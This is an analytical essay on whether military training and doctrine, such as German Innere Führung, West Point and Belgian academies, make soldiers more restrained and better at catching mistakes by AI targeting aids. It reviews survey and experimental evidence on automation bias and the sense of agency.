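If a German soldier obeys a criminal order, his guilt depends on what he knew. The original Bundestag bill for the act excused a soldier who did not recognise the crime, unless the circumstances known to him made it obvious. German military criminal law has a similar rule today.

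That rule could excuse much of what operators do in a targeting cell. Suppose an officer orders an operator to approve a strike on a man whom the software has matched to a militia, but who is a schoolteacher. If the operator sees only a name and a high score, nothing she knows makes the crime obvious. The duty to refuse can therefore restrain operators less when the system shows them less of its evidence.

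The Soldiers' Act also makes political education compulsory. Under the Bundeswehr regulation, commanders must present disputed political questions as disputed, encourage frank discussion and firmly oppose views that contradict the constitution. Soldiers must in turn keep themselves informed. They also receive instruction in the law, and military chaplains teach classes on the conduct of life.

A parliamentary commissioner, established by Article 45b of the constitution, monitors soldiers' basic rights and the principles of Innere Führung from outside the chain of command. Any soldier may write to the commissioner directly. In 2022 the office handled about 4,000 cases, including 2,343 personal petitions, and made 70 visits to units, some unannounced, according to Politik & Kultur's *Staatsbürger in Uniform*. A large number of petitions may mean that soldiers have many grievances or that they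 trust the commissioner to act on them.

### How the doctrine should change conduct

Innere Führung is almost the opposite of the shock treatment that Janowitz described. According to the regulation, soldiers must not experience service as a break with the country's values, and should encounter those values in their daily routine. A recruit whose sergeant explains orders and takes complaints seriously gets daily practice in treating people that way. The doctrine's founders held that whoever defends human dignity must treat people with dignity, and the Bundeswehr still shows recruits this maxim in basic training.

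The intended result is conscience-guided obedience, the regulation's term for a soldier carrying out an order because he understands the reason for it. Commanders are also supposed to set a goal and leave subordinates some freedom in how to reach it, which only works if the subordinates can judge for themselves.

The regulation acknowledges that soldiers differ from civilians. It states that service ultimately requires a soldier to kill in combat and to risk his own life, and it lists soldierly virtues, among them bravery, loyalty and the ability to make moral judgments. The doctrine best known for preserving civilian values therefore also teaches many military ones.

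The doctrine's weakest inference is that soldiers whose army treats them well will also treat strangers well. Selvin's finding that recruits under fearful leadership turned to more violent leisure activities gives it some support. But good treatment alone would not have restrained the Waffen SS, whose comradeship Janowitz noted, so the doctrine also needs its lessons on law and politics.

### The German record

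The army was slow to accept the doctrine. Parliament had to pass a resolution asking the defence ministry for a "coherent concept", according to a Bundeswehr history. The government's White Paper of 1970 then said that the principles were not a "mask" that soldiers could take off, and that anyone who rejected them was unfit to command. Presumably some officers had been treating them as one. A detailed regulation followed in 1972. The Bundeswehr now has a centre for the doctrine with 220 staff, according to its *Factsheet Zentrum Innere Führung* (2024).

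Decades of teaching did not prevent serious failures. In BGH (2009), the Federal Court of Justice dealt with exercises in which soldiers staged hostage-takings and degraded their own subordinates. One issue was when a soldier who had taken part could plead that he thought the exercise lawful. An order to take part was just the kind that recruits learn they may refuse. One case cannot show how often soldiers refuse such orders, but it does show that the courts were prepared to enforce the limits.

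The KSK, the army's special forces command, caused greater alarm. In 2020 the defence minister, Annegret Kramp-Karrenbauer, disbanded one of its companies after a series of far-right cases, including one in which police found weapons and explosives at a soldier's home. These men were subject to the same doctrine as everyone else. They may well have brought their politics from civilian life, since the far right also exists outside the military. But their comrades were best placed to notice, and members of a small, secretive unit have strong reasons to keep quiet.

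The surveys of conscripts described earlier do not show that the doctrine works either. Bove and colleagues found lower trust among men liable for the draft, which is awkward for an army that tries to teach respect for parliament. However, their estimate pools 15 countries, and Germany could be an exception.

None of this proves that Innere Führung is useless. The record might have been worse without it. Every soldier in the Bundeswehr serves under it, so there is no comparison group of German soldiers without it.

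Germany suspended conscription on 1 July 2011, which removed one of the doctrine's supports. Until then the parliamentary commissioner had paid particular attention to conscripts. The draft brought in men who did not want to be soldiers and who would soon tell their families about life in the barracks. An all-volunteer army loses most of these critics, and those who remain are more self-selected. Political education then has to supply some of the variety of opinion that the draft used to provide.

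A new service law, in effect since January 2026, requires men turning 18 to answer a questionnaire about their fitness and willingness to serve, but service remains voluntary unless parliament passes a further law. The law may attract people who would never have thought of joining. But because they still have to volunteer, the new intake will not be the cross-section of young men that a functioning draft could produce.

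The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a political foundation close to the Christian Democrats, has proposed two guidelines for applying the doctrine to AI: as much Innere Führung in AI as possible, and as much AI in Innere Führung as necessary. It also argues that using AI must not weaken the Bundeswehr's place in the middle of society. These proposals are not official policy, and they are too general for an operator or a software developer to act on.

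The regulation's principle that soldiers should act from understanding would be more demanding if the Bundeswehr applied it to decision-support systems. An operator can't act from understanding on a score alone. She would need to see why the software made the match and have time to think about it.

### What American soldiers in Iraq would report

In 2006 General George Casey, the American commander in Iraq, asked for an assessment of his soldiers' ethics, according to *Engaged Leadership and Battlefield Ethics*. So the army added ethics questions to its yearly mental-health survey there. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2011) reports the results for 1,320 soldiers.

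Only 36 per cent of respondents said they would report a member of their unit for mistreating a non-combatant, and 44 per cent said they would do so for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant. Thirty-seven per cent said they had themselves insulted or cursed non-combatants to their faces, 13 per cent had damaged or destroyed private property unnecessarily, and 6 per cent had hit or kicked someone unnecessarily. The answers had hardly changed when the army asked 2,195 soldiers the same questions in 2007.

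The soldiers who did not agree that they would report an unlawful killing include some who chose the middle of five answers, which ran from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The figures therefore do not mean that the majority would have covered up a killing. But an army that depends on its members to report unlawful killing would want far more than 44 per cent to say they would.

### Ninety minutes of film clips and discussion

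The general in charge of central Iraq responded by ordering a course for everyone under his command. It lasted 60 to 90 minutes and used short scenes from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down*. In one scene, soldiers search a village just after a fight. Commanders taught the leaders directly below them, who taught the next level down, until each small group of soldiers had discussed the scenes with its own leader. A script kept the main points the same at every level.

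Warner and colleagues evaluated the course in one infantry brigade of about 3,500 soldiers. They used the answers 397 of its members had given to the 2007 survey, three or four months into a 15-month tour. The course took place about four months later, in December 2007 and January 2008. Three to four months after that, the researchers invited 500 randomly chosen soldiers to complete an anonymous questionnaire, and 421 did.

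| Share of soldiers who | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Had insulted or cursed non-combatants | 29.7% | 20.7% |
| Had damaged property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Had hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| Had seen a comrade mistreat a non-combatant | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| Had met an ethical situation without knowing how to respond | 30.0% | 11.2% |
| Would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant | 36.0% | 58.9% |
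| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent one | 41.6% | 64.4% |
| Would allow torture to save a soldier's life | 38.8% | 27.3% |

These are large changes for an hour and a half of teaching. Chance could explain the drop in hitting and kicking, from 24 soldiers to 14, but not the other changes in the table. The number of soldiers who said their unit bent or ignored the rules of engagement did not clearly change, and that item is the closest to an operator's work. After the course, more than a third still did not agree that they would report a comrade for killing an innocent person.

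The study had no untrained comparison group because every brigade in the command took the course. Warner and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that more time in Iraq should, by itself, have made soldiers' conduct worse. In the 2007 survey, soldiers who had been in Iraq longer reported more misconduct and were less willing to report comrades.

A quieter period of the war could still account for part of the improvement, because the study's strongest predictor of misconduct was how much combat a soldier had seen. Soldiers who spent more than 20 hours a week outside the base scored about 11 points higher than the rest on a combat scale from 0 to 45. The researchers estimated that a difference of this size roughly doubles the odds of having hit someone or damaged property. Post-traumatic stress disorder did not predict misconduct once they took combat into account.

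Yet the questionnaire counted combat over the whole tour, while the later survey counted misconduct over just the most recent three months. By the first survey, 50 per cent of the soldiers had come under attack or ambush, and by the second, about seven months later, 51 per cent had. The same patrols may have been attacked repeatedly, or there may have been less fighting. If there was less fighting, soldiers had fewer occasions to lose their temper, whether or not they had taken a course.

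A lull in the fighting is a less obvious reason for the jump in willingness to report. Hundreds of soldiers more plausibly learned from the course what their own leaders expected than acquired new values from a few film clips. A private who has heard his lieutenant say that he wants to know about abuse runs less risk in reporting it, even if the private's opinion of abuse hasn't changed.

### Four years at West Point

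Andrew Bell studied much longer training. *Combatant socialization and norms of restraint* (Bell 2022) compares cadets at West Point with students in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps (ROTC), who train part-time at civilian universities. *Can IHL training influence military conduct in war* (Bell 2024) adds trainees from a three-month officer course and reports 1,126 trainees in total. All three programmes teach the same values and the same international humanitarian law (IHL), which protects civilians and prisoners in war, but West Point spends many more hours on them.

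Bell built his questions around what he calls the combatant's trilemma, the difficulty of achieving military success while keeping both one's own soldiers and civilians safe. Ratner, in *How to Train Your Dragoon*, gives the example of an enemy outpost next to a civilian family's house. An airstrike destroys the outpost without risking any soldiers, but it may hit the house. Sending troops in protects the family but puts the soldiers at risk. Leaving the outpost alone keeps both the soldiers and the family safe, but the enemy still holds it.

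First-year cadets at West Point and in ROTC gave similar answers, tending to accept killing a civilian to save a soldier but not to accomplish a mission. By the final year, both groups were less willing to approve of killing civilians for the mission. West Point cadets had also turned against killing a civilian to save a soldier and become more willing to risk their own unit to spare civilians, while ROTC cadets hardly changed on either point. Civilian students' answers did not change during university, so age is unlikely to explain the cadets' changes.

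The similar starting points make it less likely that West Point recruits gentler people. But Bell surveyed different people at the beginning and the end, so drop-out could have produced some of the shift. Final-year cadets have also spent four years learning which answer their instructors want. West Point differs from ROTC in much more than hours of law, so the comparison cannot show which part of its training mattered.

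Bell surveyed veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan about their unit leaders' conduct in war. The veterans reported that West Point graduates enforced the law of war more often than other officers but were no stricter about rules in general, which suggests that they were not just keener on discipline. The answers also pointed to West Point graduates putting more emphasis on values and on protecting civilians, but those two differences were not statistically significant.

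Bell's strongest correlation is that units whose leader said that protecting civilians was right, or part of being an American soldier, were much more likely to give priority to protecting them, even after Bell allowed for the threat, the unit's morale and other conditions. However, the same veteran described both the leader and the unit's conduct, so pride in his old unit, or disgust with it, may have influenced both answers. Independent records of civilian deaths would be better evidence.

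Bell, Gift and Monten (2022), in *The moral foundations of restraint*, surveyed soon-to-be officers in 12 ROTC battalions and found that those who leaned Democratic generally gave more priority to protecting civilians than those who leaned Republican. Training did not fully remove the gap. Officers who pass the same course may therefore still weigh civilian lives differently because of convictions they held before they joined.

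### The law and the opinion of comrades

Most soldiers spend much more time with their comrades than with an ethics instructor. For *The Roots of Restraint in War* (2018), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and six scholars spent two years studying what makes fighters show restraint. They examined two state armies and several kinds of armed group in eight case studies across five countries.

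In one case, the researchers surveyed more than 400 soldiers in the Australian army. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, officers were more likely to exercise restraint when a legal assessment and the opinion of their unit agreed. The combination worked better than either influence alone, and it affected officers more than enlisted soldiers. That difference is a concern for anyone designing a targeting cell, because many of the operators may be enlisted.

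Oxfam's *What restrains extreme violence* quotes the study's general conclusion that teaching the law together with the values behind it influences behaviour more than teaching the law alone. But Fiona Terry, who co-wrote the study, said in an ICRC statement that training in humanitarian law "continues to make a real difference on the battlefield".

Comrades can also undo what an instructor teaches. A new operator may learn that every match needs a second source, then hear the crew laugh at someone who asked for one. The soldiers in Iraq discussed the films with the people they would patrol with, which may be one reason such a short course appeared to work.

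### Preserving civilian norms or replacing them

Good ethics training may protect the norms that people bring from home against the pressures of war, or it may give them a military ethic of restraint that they did not have before. These two accounts lead to different advice about how long operators should serve and how much contact they should have with home, so an army that trains operators needs to know which is closer to the truth.

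Innere Führung is based mainly on the idea of preserving civilian norms. The gap between Democratic and Republican cadets shows that such norms can survive training. The Iraq results fit this idea fairly well. Soldiers who had seen more combat behaved worse, which suggests that war weakened standards they already had, and a brief reminder from their leaders may have helped restore those standards.

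Bell's findings on cadets count against this view. If West Point had only preserved the views its cadets arrived with, the final-year cadets should have answered like the first-years. Instead, they had reversed their position on killing a civilian to save a soldier, after four years that Ratner describes as largely disconnected from civilian life. The ROTC cadets, who stayed among civilian students, kept the harsher view they had started with. On this question, at least, the army seems to have taught the more restrained answer.

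The first-years had already chosen the army, so they may have sided with its soldiers more readily than typical civilians would. But most people would put the lives of friends above those of strangers. An officer has to learn that his own soldiers accepted a risk that the family next door did not.

What an army teaches its recruits matters more than how thoroughly it separates them from home. West Point combined isolation with many hours of ethics teaching, so its results do not show that isolation itself makes people humane. An academy that isolated its cadets and taught them to despise the enemy would presumably get a different result. The effects of the Argentine draft also depended on who was in power.

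If an operator spares bystanders because her commanders insist on it, her restraint can disappear when new commanders want more strikes. Joyce (2021), in *Mixed Messages*, identifies a related problem in American training of foreign forces, which teaches them to respect human rights and to defer to civilian authority. Joyce argues that abuses can follow because these two norms conflict. A government may order its soldiers to violate human rights, and even soldiers who have learned both norms well must then choose which to follow.

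None of these studies tested its programme on people working with AI. The questions about misconduct in Iraq covered insulting people, hitting them and damaging property, which an operator in an office has little chance to do. Bell asked about known civilians and known risks, but an operator may not realise that someone is a civilian if the software has labelled him a fighter. Recognising that mistake takes practice in judging a machine's output, which none of the courses offered.

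An operator far from the front usually has no comrades in danger and has to weigh the mission against civilians. In Bell's results, even the part-time ROTC cadets became more restrained on that choice, so an army might not need training as long or expensive as West Point's to teach it. When troops under fire ask for a strike, the operator faces a harder choice between their lives and those of the people nearby. Only the West Point cadets had changed on that choice.

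## Experiments that give soldiers, cadets and civilians the same task

To learn whether soldiers catch a machine's mistakes more often than civilians do, researchers have to give both groups the same task and the same false advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, did this with cadets at West Point. Psychologists in Belgium have studied whether military service changes people's sense of agency, the feeling that they control their own actions. They began with human orders and later added advice from a machine.

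### One round of the aircraft task

The 236 cadets took part in May 2025. The director of their compulsory course in international relations had emailed 529 cadets, offering a bonus of 0.1 per cent of the course's points for taking part. The civilians came from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. To make the groups more alike, the researchers kept only the 702 civilians who had been to university and were no older than 25.

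Participants identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, using a guide that shows three features to check: the taper of the wings, the shape of the wingtips and the shape of the tail. They first practise on five clear pictures with no time limit and are told after each one whether they were right. They then complete ten rounds, the first five easier than the rest.

Suppose the next picture shows an aircraft with part of its outline hidden. The participant has ten seconds, decides that the tail looks friendly, and answers "friendly". He then reads that an AI algorithm has identified the aircraft as an enemy and has undergone extensive testing in these conditions. His first answer appears below this message, and he can keep it or change it.

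The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", whether the message described the adviser as well tested or still in training, and whether the advice was right. In about one round in nine, participants received no advice and their first answer stood. The researchers counted mistakes only in the easy rounds, where participants could always check the advice against the guide, because some of the harder pictures hid one feature completely.

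Kahn and colleagues thought the result could go either way. Officers might rely on a machine because they expect to fight at high speed, know how limited their own judgment is under pressure, and may understand little about how AI fails. But West Point teaches every cadet something about AI and about decisions with grave consequences, and cadets know they may one day use such tools in combat.

### How often people followed wrong advice

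Cadets followed wrong advice from the AI less than half as often as civilians did.

| Easy rounds with AI advice | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 1,592 | 516 |
| Participant followed wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Researchers counted correct advice as rejected | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Adjusted probability of following advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

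The 9.0 and 3.9 per cent are shares of all these rounds, including those in which the advice was right and could not have misled anyone. About half the advice was wrong by design, so the civilians made 143 mistakes in roughly 796 rounds with wrong advice, or 18.0 per cent, and the cadets made 20 in roughly 258, or 7.8 per cent. The adjusted probabilities in the last row are close to these figures. They come from a regression that is limited to wrong-advice rounds and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. These higher figures are more useful to an army because they estimate how often a person fails to stop a mistake the machine has made.

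The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But the cadets' result is based on only 20 mistakes, and the plausible range for their adjusted probability is 4.4 to 12.1 per cent.

The figures for rejected advice probably overstate how often participants ignored the AI. Taken literally, they mean that both groups ignored it about nine times in ten when it was right, but the researchers treated advice as followed only if the participant changed his answer. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, there should have been about 524 easy rounds with AI advice. The paper counts 516, so its total appears to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, received correct advice and kept his answer would then count as having rejected it.

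Kahn and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion is far more common than automation bias in both groups, and that whatever protects cadets from one does not reduce the other. If the count includes agreement, the data cannot support either conclusion. The researchers acknowledge that their measure does not distinguish distrust of the system from participants' confidence in their own answers.

The paper also gives two conflicting sets of figures for how often people changed their answers at all. The rate is 0.116 for civilians and 0.065 for cadets in the text, but 0.23 and 0.14 in the tables. The paper does not explain why the table figures are about twice as high. In both sets, cadets changed their answers a little more than half as often as civilians, so the comparison holds even though the actual rates are unclear.

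Cadets changed their answers less often than civilians, so they might just have been more stubborn, which would have made them reject good advice as well as bad. If exactly half the advice was correct, the table implies that the cadets accepted about 29 useful corrections and 20 harmful ones, while the civilians accepted about 78 and 143. These estimates could be off by a dozen or more in each group, but they suggest that the cadets did more than stick to their first answers.

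Cadets also changed their answers more often when the message described the adviser as well tested (a rate of 0.085, by the figures in the text) than when it described the adviser as still in training (0.046). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to them. The young civilians hardly reacted to either description. Attention to test results would help an operator in the field, but it could not help anyone in this experiment, because chance decided whether the well-tested adviser was right.

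### Whether West Point's training explains the gap

The civilians may have followed bad advice because they were poor at the task. In the practice rounds they averaged 52 per cent, where guessing would give 50, while the cadets averaged 77. Someone who cannot tell the aircraft apart, and who reads that a well-tested algorithm can, has a good reason to defer to it, unlike someone who trusts a machine over what they can clearly see. The gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds with two possible answers each are a very crude measure of skill.

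Knowledge of AI does not explain the gap either, at least in this experiment. The cadets scored 0.41 on an index of AI background that runs from 0 to 1, and the civilians scored 0.25. If that knowledge were the reason the cadets made fewer mistakes, people with higher scores should also have made fewer mistakes within each group, but in the regression, they did not. Belonging to the West Point sample predicted fewer mistakes, while AI background, opinions of AI, practice scores, age and sex did not.

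Cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, and the academy selects its students, so whatever sets the cadets apart from the civilians could have been present before they arrived. The cadets also all attended one American institution, while the civilians came from nine countries, including China and Russia. Fewer than half of the cadets whom the director invited took part, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest.

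The surveys were also three years apart, and AI chatbots became popular in between. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little, because recognising a wing shape takes no knowledge of technology and the average person still knows little about AI. They concede that some of the cadets' higher AI scores reflect the later date. Civilians who have since caught a chatbot inventing facts may be warier of a confident algorithm in 2025 than they were in 2022.

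A better test would give cadets the aircraft task in their first week and again before graduation, alongside students at a comparably selective university. This looks feasible, since Bell has already surveyed first-year and final-year cadets at the academy.

The sample also contains no experienced officers and no enlisted soldiers. Kahn and colleagues recommend testing both groups, since their age, education and experience might make them more or less prone to these errors. The researchers say that training seems to make appropriate use of AI more likely, but that they cannot prove it.

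### How much knowledge of AI helps

The evidence that people who know more about AI use it better comes mainly from the full survey of 9,000 adults. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little, then levelled off among those with the most AI background. They compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their understanding.

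The beginning of the curve is a problem for armies. A recruit who has never used a target-recognition program may doubt everything it shows, but after an afternoon's demonstration on well-chosen pictures, he may trust it more than he should. A short introductory course could therefore replace too much doubt with too much trust.

The upper end of the curve is less certain because very few people scored that high. Only 25 of the 9,000 respondents correctly answered both questions about how AI works, compared with 33 of the 236 cadets. Neither experiment taught anyone about AI, so the pattern could also come from other differences between people who learn about AI and people who don't. Someone who follows technical news, for example, may be more sceptical by temperament.

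These experiments also did not show how people behave with a machine that is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. People have little reason to stay alert when software is reliable. The cadets' 8.3 per cent comes from advice that was wrong half the time, and they might well follow a higher share of a better system's rare mistakes.

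Operators who follow a higher share of a program's errors do not necessarily let more mistakes through. If a program makes 1,000 recommendations and half are wrong, operators who follow 8 per cent of the errors let 40 through. If a better program makes 20 errors in 1,000 recommendations and its operators follow 18 of them, fewer mistakes get through, but the operators catch only two and so give little protection to the people those errors could harm.

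The information the software shows may matter as much as the user's education. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti (2025), which found that the best designs make people check the output independently. Explanations can do harm if they are too simple or too demanding, especially for people who know little about AI. An operator who had to record what she saw in the video before seeing the software's score would at least have her own opinion to compare with it.

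### What soldiers say about trusting AI

In questionnaires, the cadets were both more excited about AI and more wary of it than the civilians. Kahn and colleagues scored each statement by subtracting the percentage who disagreed from the percentage who agreed. The statement that AI is exciting scored 79.5 among cadets and 61.6 among civilians, and the statement that AI is dangerous scored 36.2 among cadets and 16.2 among civilians. Civilians tended to agree that AI is on balance more accurate than humans (26.6), while cadets leaned slightly towards disagreeing (−6.9).

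Averaging all these answers would have hidden the difference, because the cadets scored 0.61 and the civilians 0.59 on the combined index of trust. An army that tracks its operators' general trust in AI could therefore miss how often they expect the machine to be wrong, which is the opinion most relevant to their work.

Surveys by Paul Lushenko suggest that it is common in the American forces to trust AI but be cautious about its use. He and Robert Sparrow surveyed cadets (2024), and he later ran a separate survey experiment in the American military (2025). According to Kahn and colleagues' summary, some military respondents trust AI in principle but keep a "conservative understanding" of how armies should use and oversee it.

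A Dutch survey from 2019 found a preference for human control of drones. In it, 149 military and 90 civilian staff of the defence ministry judged a scenario in which a drone attacks a car approaching a convoy near Mosul, killing four people in the car and five children playing near the road. Some respondents read that a human operated the drone, and others that it was autonomous. The deaths were the same in both versions, but respondents trusted the human-operated drone more, felt less anxious about it and thought its actions showed more respect for human dignity.

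That result combines soldiers with civilian staff, and about 40 military contacts passed the questionnaire on to people they knew, so it is weak evidence about the effect of service. It shows how people judge a weapon when someone describes it to them. The same people might still accept a computer's suggestion when they have to decide for themselves, since a suggestion formally leaves a human in charge.

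### Measuring the sense of agency

People may give the most flattering answer when asked how responsible they feel, so psychologists often measure the sense of agency through time perception. A participant presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later and estimates the gap. The gap seems shorter to people who chose to press the key than to people who did not choose to. Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020) planned the experiment in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* using an earlier one, in which estimates averaged 367 milliseconds when participants chose freely and 426 when they followed orders.

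For the 2020 study, Caspar's team paired young men at Belgium's Royal Military Academy and at civilian universities. One man in each pair was the agent, who could press one key to give the other a painful electric shock and earn money, or another key to spare him. They later swapped roles. In some rounds the agent decided for himself, and in others an experimenter told him which key to press. Each key press also set off a tone, and the agent estimated the delay between the press and the tone.

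The researchers compared each estimate with that person's own average. In the table, a lower score means a stronger sense of agency.

| Group | Free choice | Under orders |
|---|---|---|
| 39 civilian students | −0.168 | 0.106 |
| 38 first-year cadets | −0.026 | No significant difference from free choice |
| 27 privates | −0.010 | No significant difference from free choice |
| 30 newly commissioned lieutenants | −0.127 | 0.087 |

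Civilians felt less agency over their actions when they acted under orders. First-year cadets and privates showed no such drop. The lieutenants, whom the study calls senior cadets, had trained as officers for about five years and responded much as the civilians did. For the first two groups in the table, it made no difference whether a uniformed captain or a civilian scientist gave the orders.

Caspar and colleagues suggest that people who constantly take orders come to experience even their free choices as if they were following orders. They think officer training may restore a sense of authorship by making people accountable for what they and their subordinates do. If so, an army can teach this sense, and currently teaches it more to officers than to the soldiers who carry out their orders.

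The method gives some reason to doubt the first part of this explanation. Each person's scores are measured from his own average, so someone whose estimates are the same in both situations will score close to zero in both, whether he always feels like the author of his actions or never does. The scores show that orders made little difference to first-year cadets and privates, but they are much weaker evidence that these men had a lower sense of agency overall.

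Military life can hardly have caused the first-year cadets' result, either. The team tested them at the beginning of their training, so that the men in each pair would not know each other well. The cadets were about three years younger than the civilians. The researchers found no convincing signs of self-selection. The cadets were less impulsive and scored higher on social dominance, but neither trait was linked to the effect of orders. Some other difference that existed before enlistment still seems a more likely cause than a few days or weeks in uniform.

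The evidence for officer training is somewhat better. The lieutenants' stronger sense of agency is hard to explain by drop-out, because a follow-up found that junior cadets who stayed in the academy had shown a lower sense of agency than those who left. However, the study compared different people at each stage rather than following the same cadets from their first year to their commission. The direct comparison between lieutenants and junior cadets in free choice also did not reach statistical significance.

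The academy lost the young men who felt most strongly that their actions were their own. They may have disliked obeying, or instructors may have found them difficult. Losing them is a little troubling, because an army that wants operators to question a doubtful target might have wanted to keep them.

Under orders, lieutenants had no stronger sense of agency than anyone else by the time measure, but their brains responded more strongly to the tone. The electrical response averaged about 10.7 microvolts in lieutenants, 7.7 in junior cadets and 6.9 in privates. Caspar's team took this response as a sign of how fully a person was registering the outcome. Education can also affect it, and the lieutenants had master's degrees while privates need only an elementary school certificate. The team thinks education is an unlikely cause, because the lieutenants' response was no stronger than the junior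 cadets' when they chose freely.

In *Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018), volunteers took turns as commander, agent and victim. The agents' sense of agency fell when they received orders, and the commanders' fell when they gave them, so the feeling of authorship does not necessarily pass down the chain with the order. In a targeting cell, the operator might regard a strike as the officer's act, while the officer regards it as the operator's or the software's.

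### Refusing an order to hurt someone

Almost nobody disobeyed in the 2020 study, so it could not show whether a strong sense of agency helps people refuse. A later experiment made refusal easier. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* (Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues, 2025) compared 53 Belgian officer cadets in their third and fourth years with 56 civilians. Each participant lay in a brain scanner and watched live video of another person's hand. In each of two sessions, an experimenter told the participant to give a shock 80 times and to withhold it 40 times. He also told participants plainly that they did not have to follow his instructions.

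The victim was an actor, and the researchers had secretly turned the shocks down to a painless level that still made the hand twitch. Participants had seen the researchers set the original level and believed the shocks hurt.

Every cadet refused at least one order to give a shock, but civilians refused more often. In one session, 62 per cent of cadets and 75 per cent of civilians refused at least a tenth of the orders. In the other, 66 per cent of cadets and 71 per cent of civilians did. Six cadets refused more than nine-tenths of the orders.

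Cadets were also less likely to be cruel on their own initiative. Five civilians gave many shocks when the experimenter had told them not to, and no cadet did. An army might reasonably be pleased with both results, since its members would be more predictable than civilians, but the victim of an unlawful order would benefit only from the second.

The difference in payment may have affected the comparison. Participants earned five cents for each shock they gave. Civilians kept the money, but Belgian cadets are not allowed to earn extra pay during working hours, so theirs went to a charity of their choice. Cadets therefore had an excuse that civilians lacked, because they could tell themselves that each shock did some good.

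Cadets with a stronger sense of agency tended to refuse more often (a correlation of 0.43 on the main time measure). So did those who said they felt bad or sorry after giving a shock. A sense of agency may help people resist an order, but the same findings would appear if some people were kinder to begin with and felt more involved because they cared about the victim.

The cadets seemed to have a weaker sense of agency than civilians when they refused. However, this difference disappeared when Tricoche and colleagues measured agency differently, and they cite two earlier studies that found no difference between officer cadets and civilians. These experiments do not firmly establish that military service weakens the sense of agency in future officers, and the evidence about privates comes from 27 men.

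### A drone operator with an aggressive or cautious adviser

The Belgian researchers then replaced the person giving orders with a computer. In *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023) gave the task to 31 third- and fourth-year cadets who had all studied some of the law of war. The cadet plays a drone operator watching a radar display of 2,500 small squares. One hundred light grey squares each represent ten allied soldiers, and in two-thirds of the rounds a single white square represents an enemy.

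If the cadet holds fire, the enemy will kill five allies. If he attacks, the enemy dies, but any allies less than five squares away may die too. The best choice is obvious when the enemy is alone. When several groups of allies are nearby, the cadet must weigh five certain deaths against a larger number of possible ones. In some rounds he has no help, in some the computer gives him information about the enemy and the risk, and in others it recommends what to do.

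Salatino and colleagues cite Rovira and others (2007), who found that when a highly reliable system was wrong, people made fewer correct decisions if it had recommended a decision than if it had only supplied information. They also cite a flight-simulator experiment by Berberian and others (2012), in which the pilots' sense of agency fell as automation increased.

*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025) reports another experiment with this kind of task. Cadets completed one block of rounds without help, one with an aggressive AI and one with a conservative AI. The AI's advice influenced their decisions in the morally difficult rounds. The cadets also said they felt less responsible when they worked with either AI.

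The cadets' time estimates, by contrast, indicated a stronger implicit sense of agency in the morally difficult rounds than in the others. So a person may have a strong implicit sense that a hard choice was his own action and still say afterwards that he was less responsible because a machine had advised him. An inquiry that relies on what operators say about their responsibility would miss part of how they experienced the decision.

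These results matter more for norms than those of the aircraft task. A participant who follows wrong advice about whether an aircraft is hostile makes a factual mistake. The cadets were answering a question of values, whether to risk forty allies to stop an enemy who will kill five, and their answers still depended partly on how someone had set up the software. An army could then change what its operators do by making its targeting program more aggressive, without changing their beliefs about killing.

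The drone experiments had no civilian comparison group, so they don't show whether cadets resist such influence better than other people. The bystanders in the original task were fellow soldiers. Bell's first-year cadets put soldiers' lives above civilians', so people might accept an aggressive AI's advice more readily when those at risk are strangers.

The setting of a decision can shift people's values too. Christen, Narvaez and colleagues (2021), in *Trolley dilemma in the sky*, put American Air Force cadets and civilian students in a drone simulator. In some missions they could sacrifice one person to save five. They were less willing to do so when the one person had a higher social value, and this effect was stronger in military missions than in firefighting missions. People apparently don't apply one fixed rule from civilian life to every decision about killing. Part of what looks like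 a military norm may be a response to being told that the mission is military.

### Being accurate and feeling responsible

An operator can be accurate without feeling responsible. She may correctly confirm that the man in a house is an enemy commander, pass the match on, and regard the strike as somebody else's decision. If his children are asleep in the next room, her skill at recognising false matches will not protect them, because the match is correct. She might protect them if she believed that she would be partly responsible for their deaths and should raise the matter.

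Feeling responsible doesn't make an operator accurate either. She may feel remorse over every strike and still have accepted a false match, because she never learned that the program misclassifies farm tools as rifles. Remorse may make her check the next recommendation more carefully, but it may also make her reject correct matches at random, and soldiers who needed those strikes could die.

None of these experiments measured both qualities in the same people before and after training. The West Point comparison suggests that cadets are better at catching a machine's mistakes, although selection and skill at the task may explain much of the difference. The Belgian work gives some hope that officer training strengthens the sense of agency, but only when officers are free to choose. In the scanner experiment, cadets with two or three years of officer training obeyed harmful orders more often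 than civilians.

The results are least encouraging for enlisted soldiers. Researchers have not given them the aircraft task, and the Belgian privates had the weakest response to the outcomes of their actions. If an army trains its officers to be accountable but has privates approve the software's output, those privates may have had the least preparation for either part of the job.

Kahn and colleagues note that standing procedures might also instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The resulting errors would look like automation bias, but the organisation would have caused them. An operator who had learned to recognise the algorithm's mistakes would still have to be willing to break the procedure to act on that knowledge.

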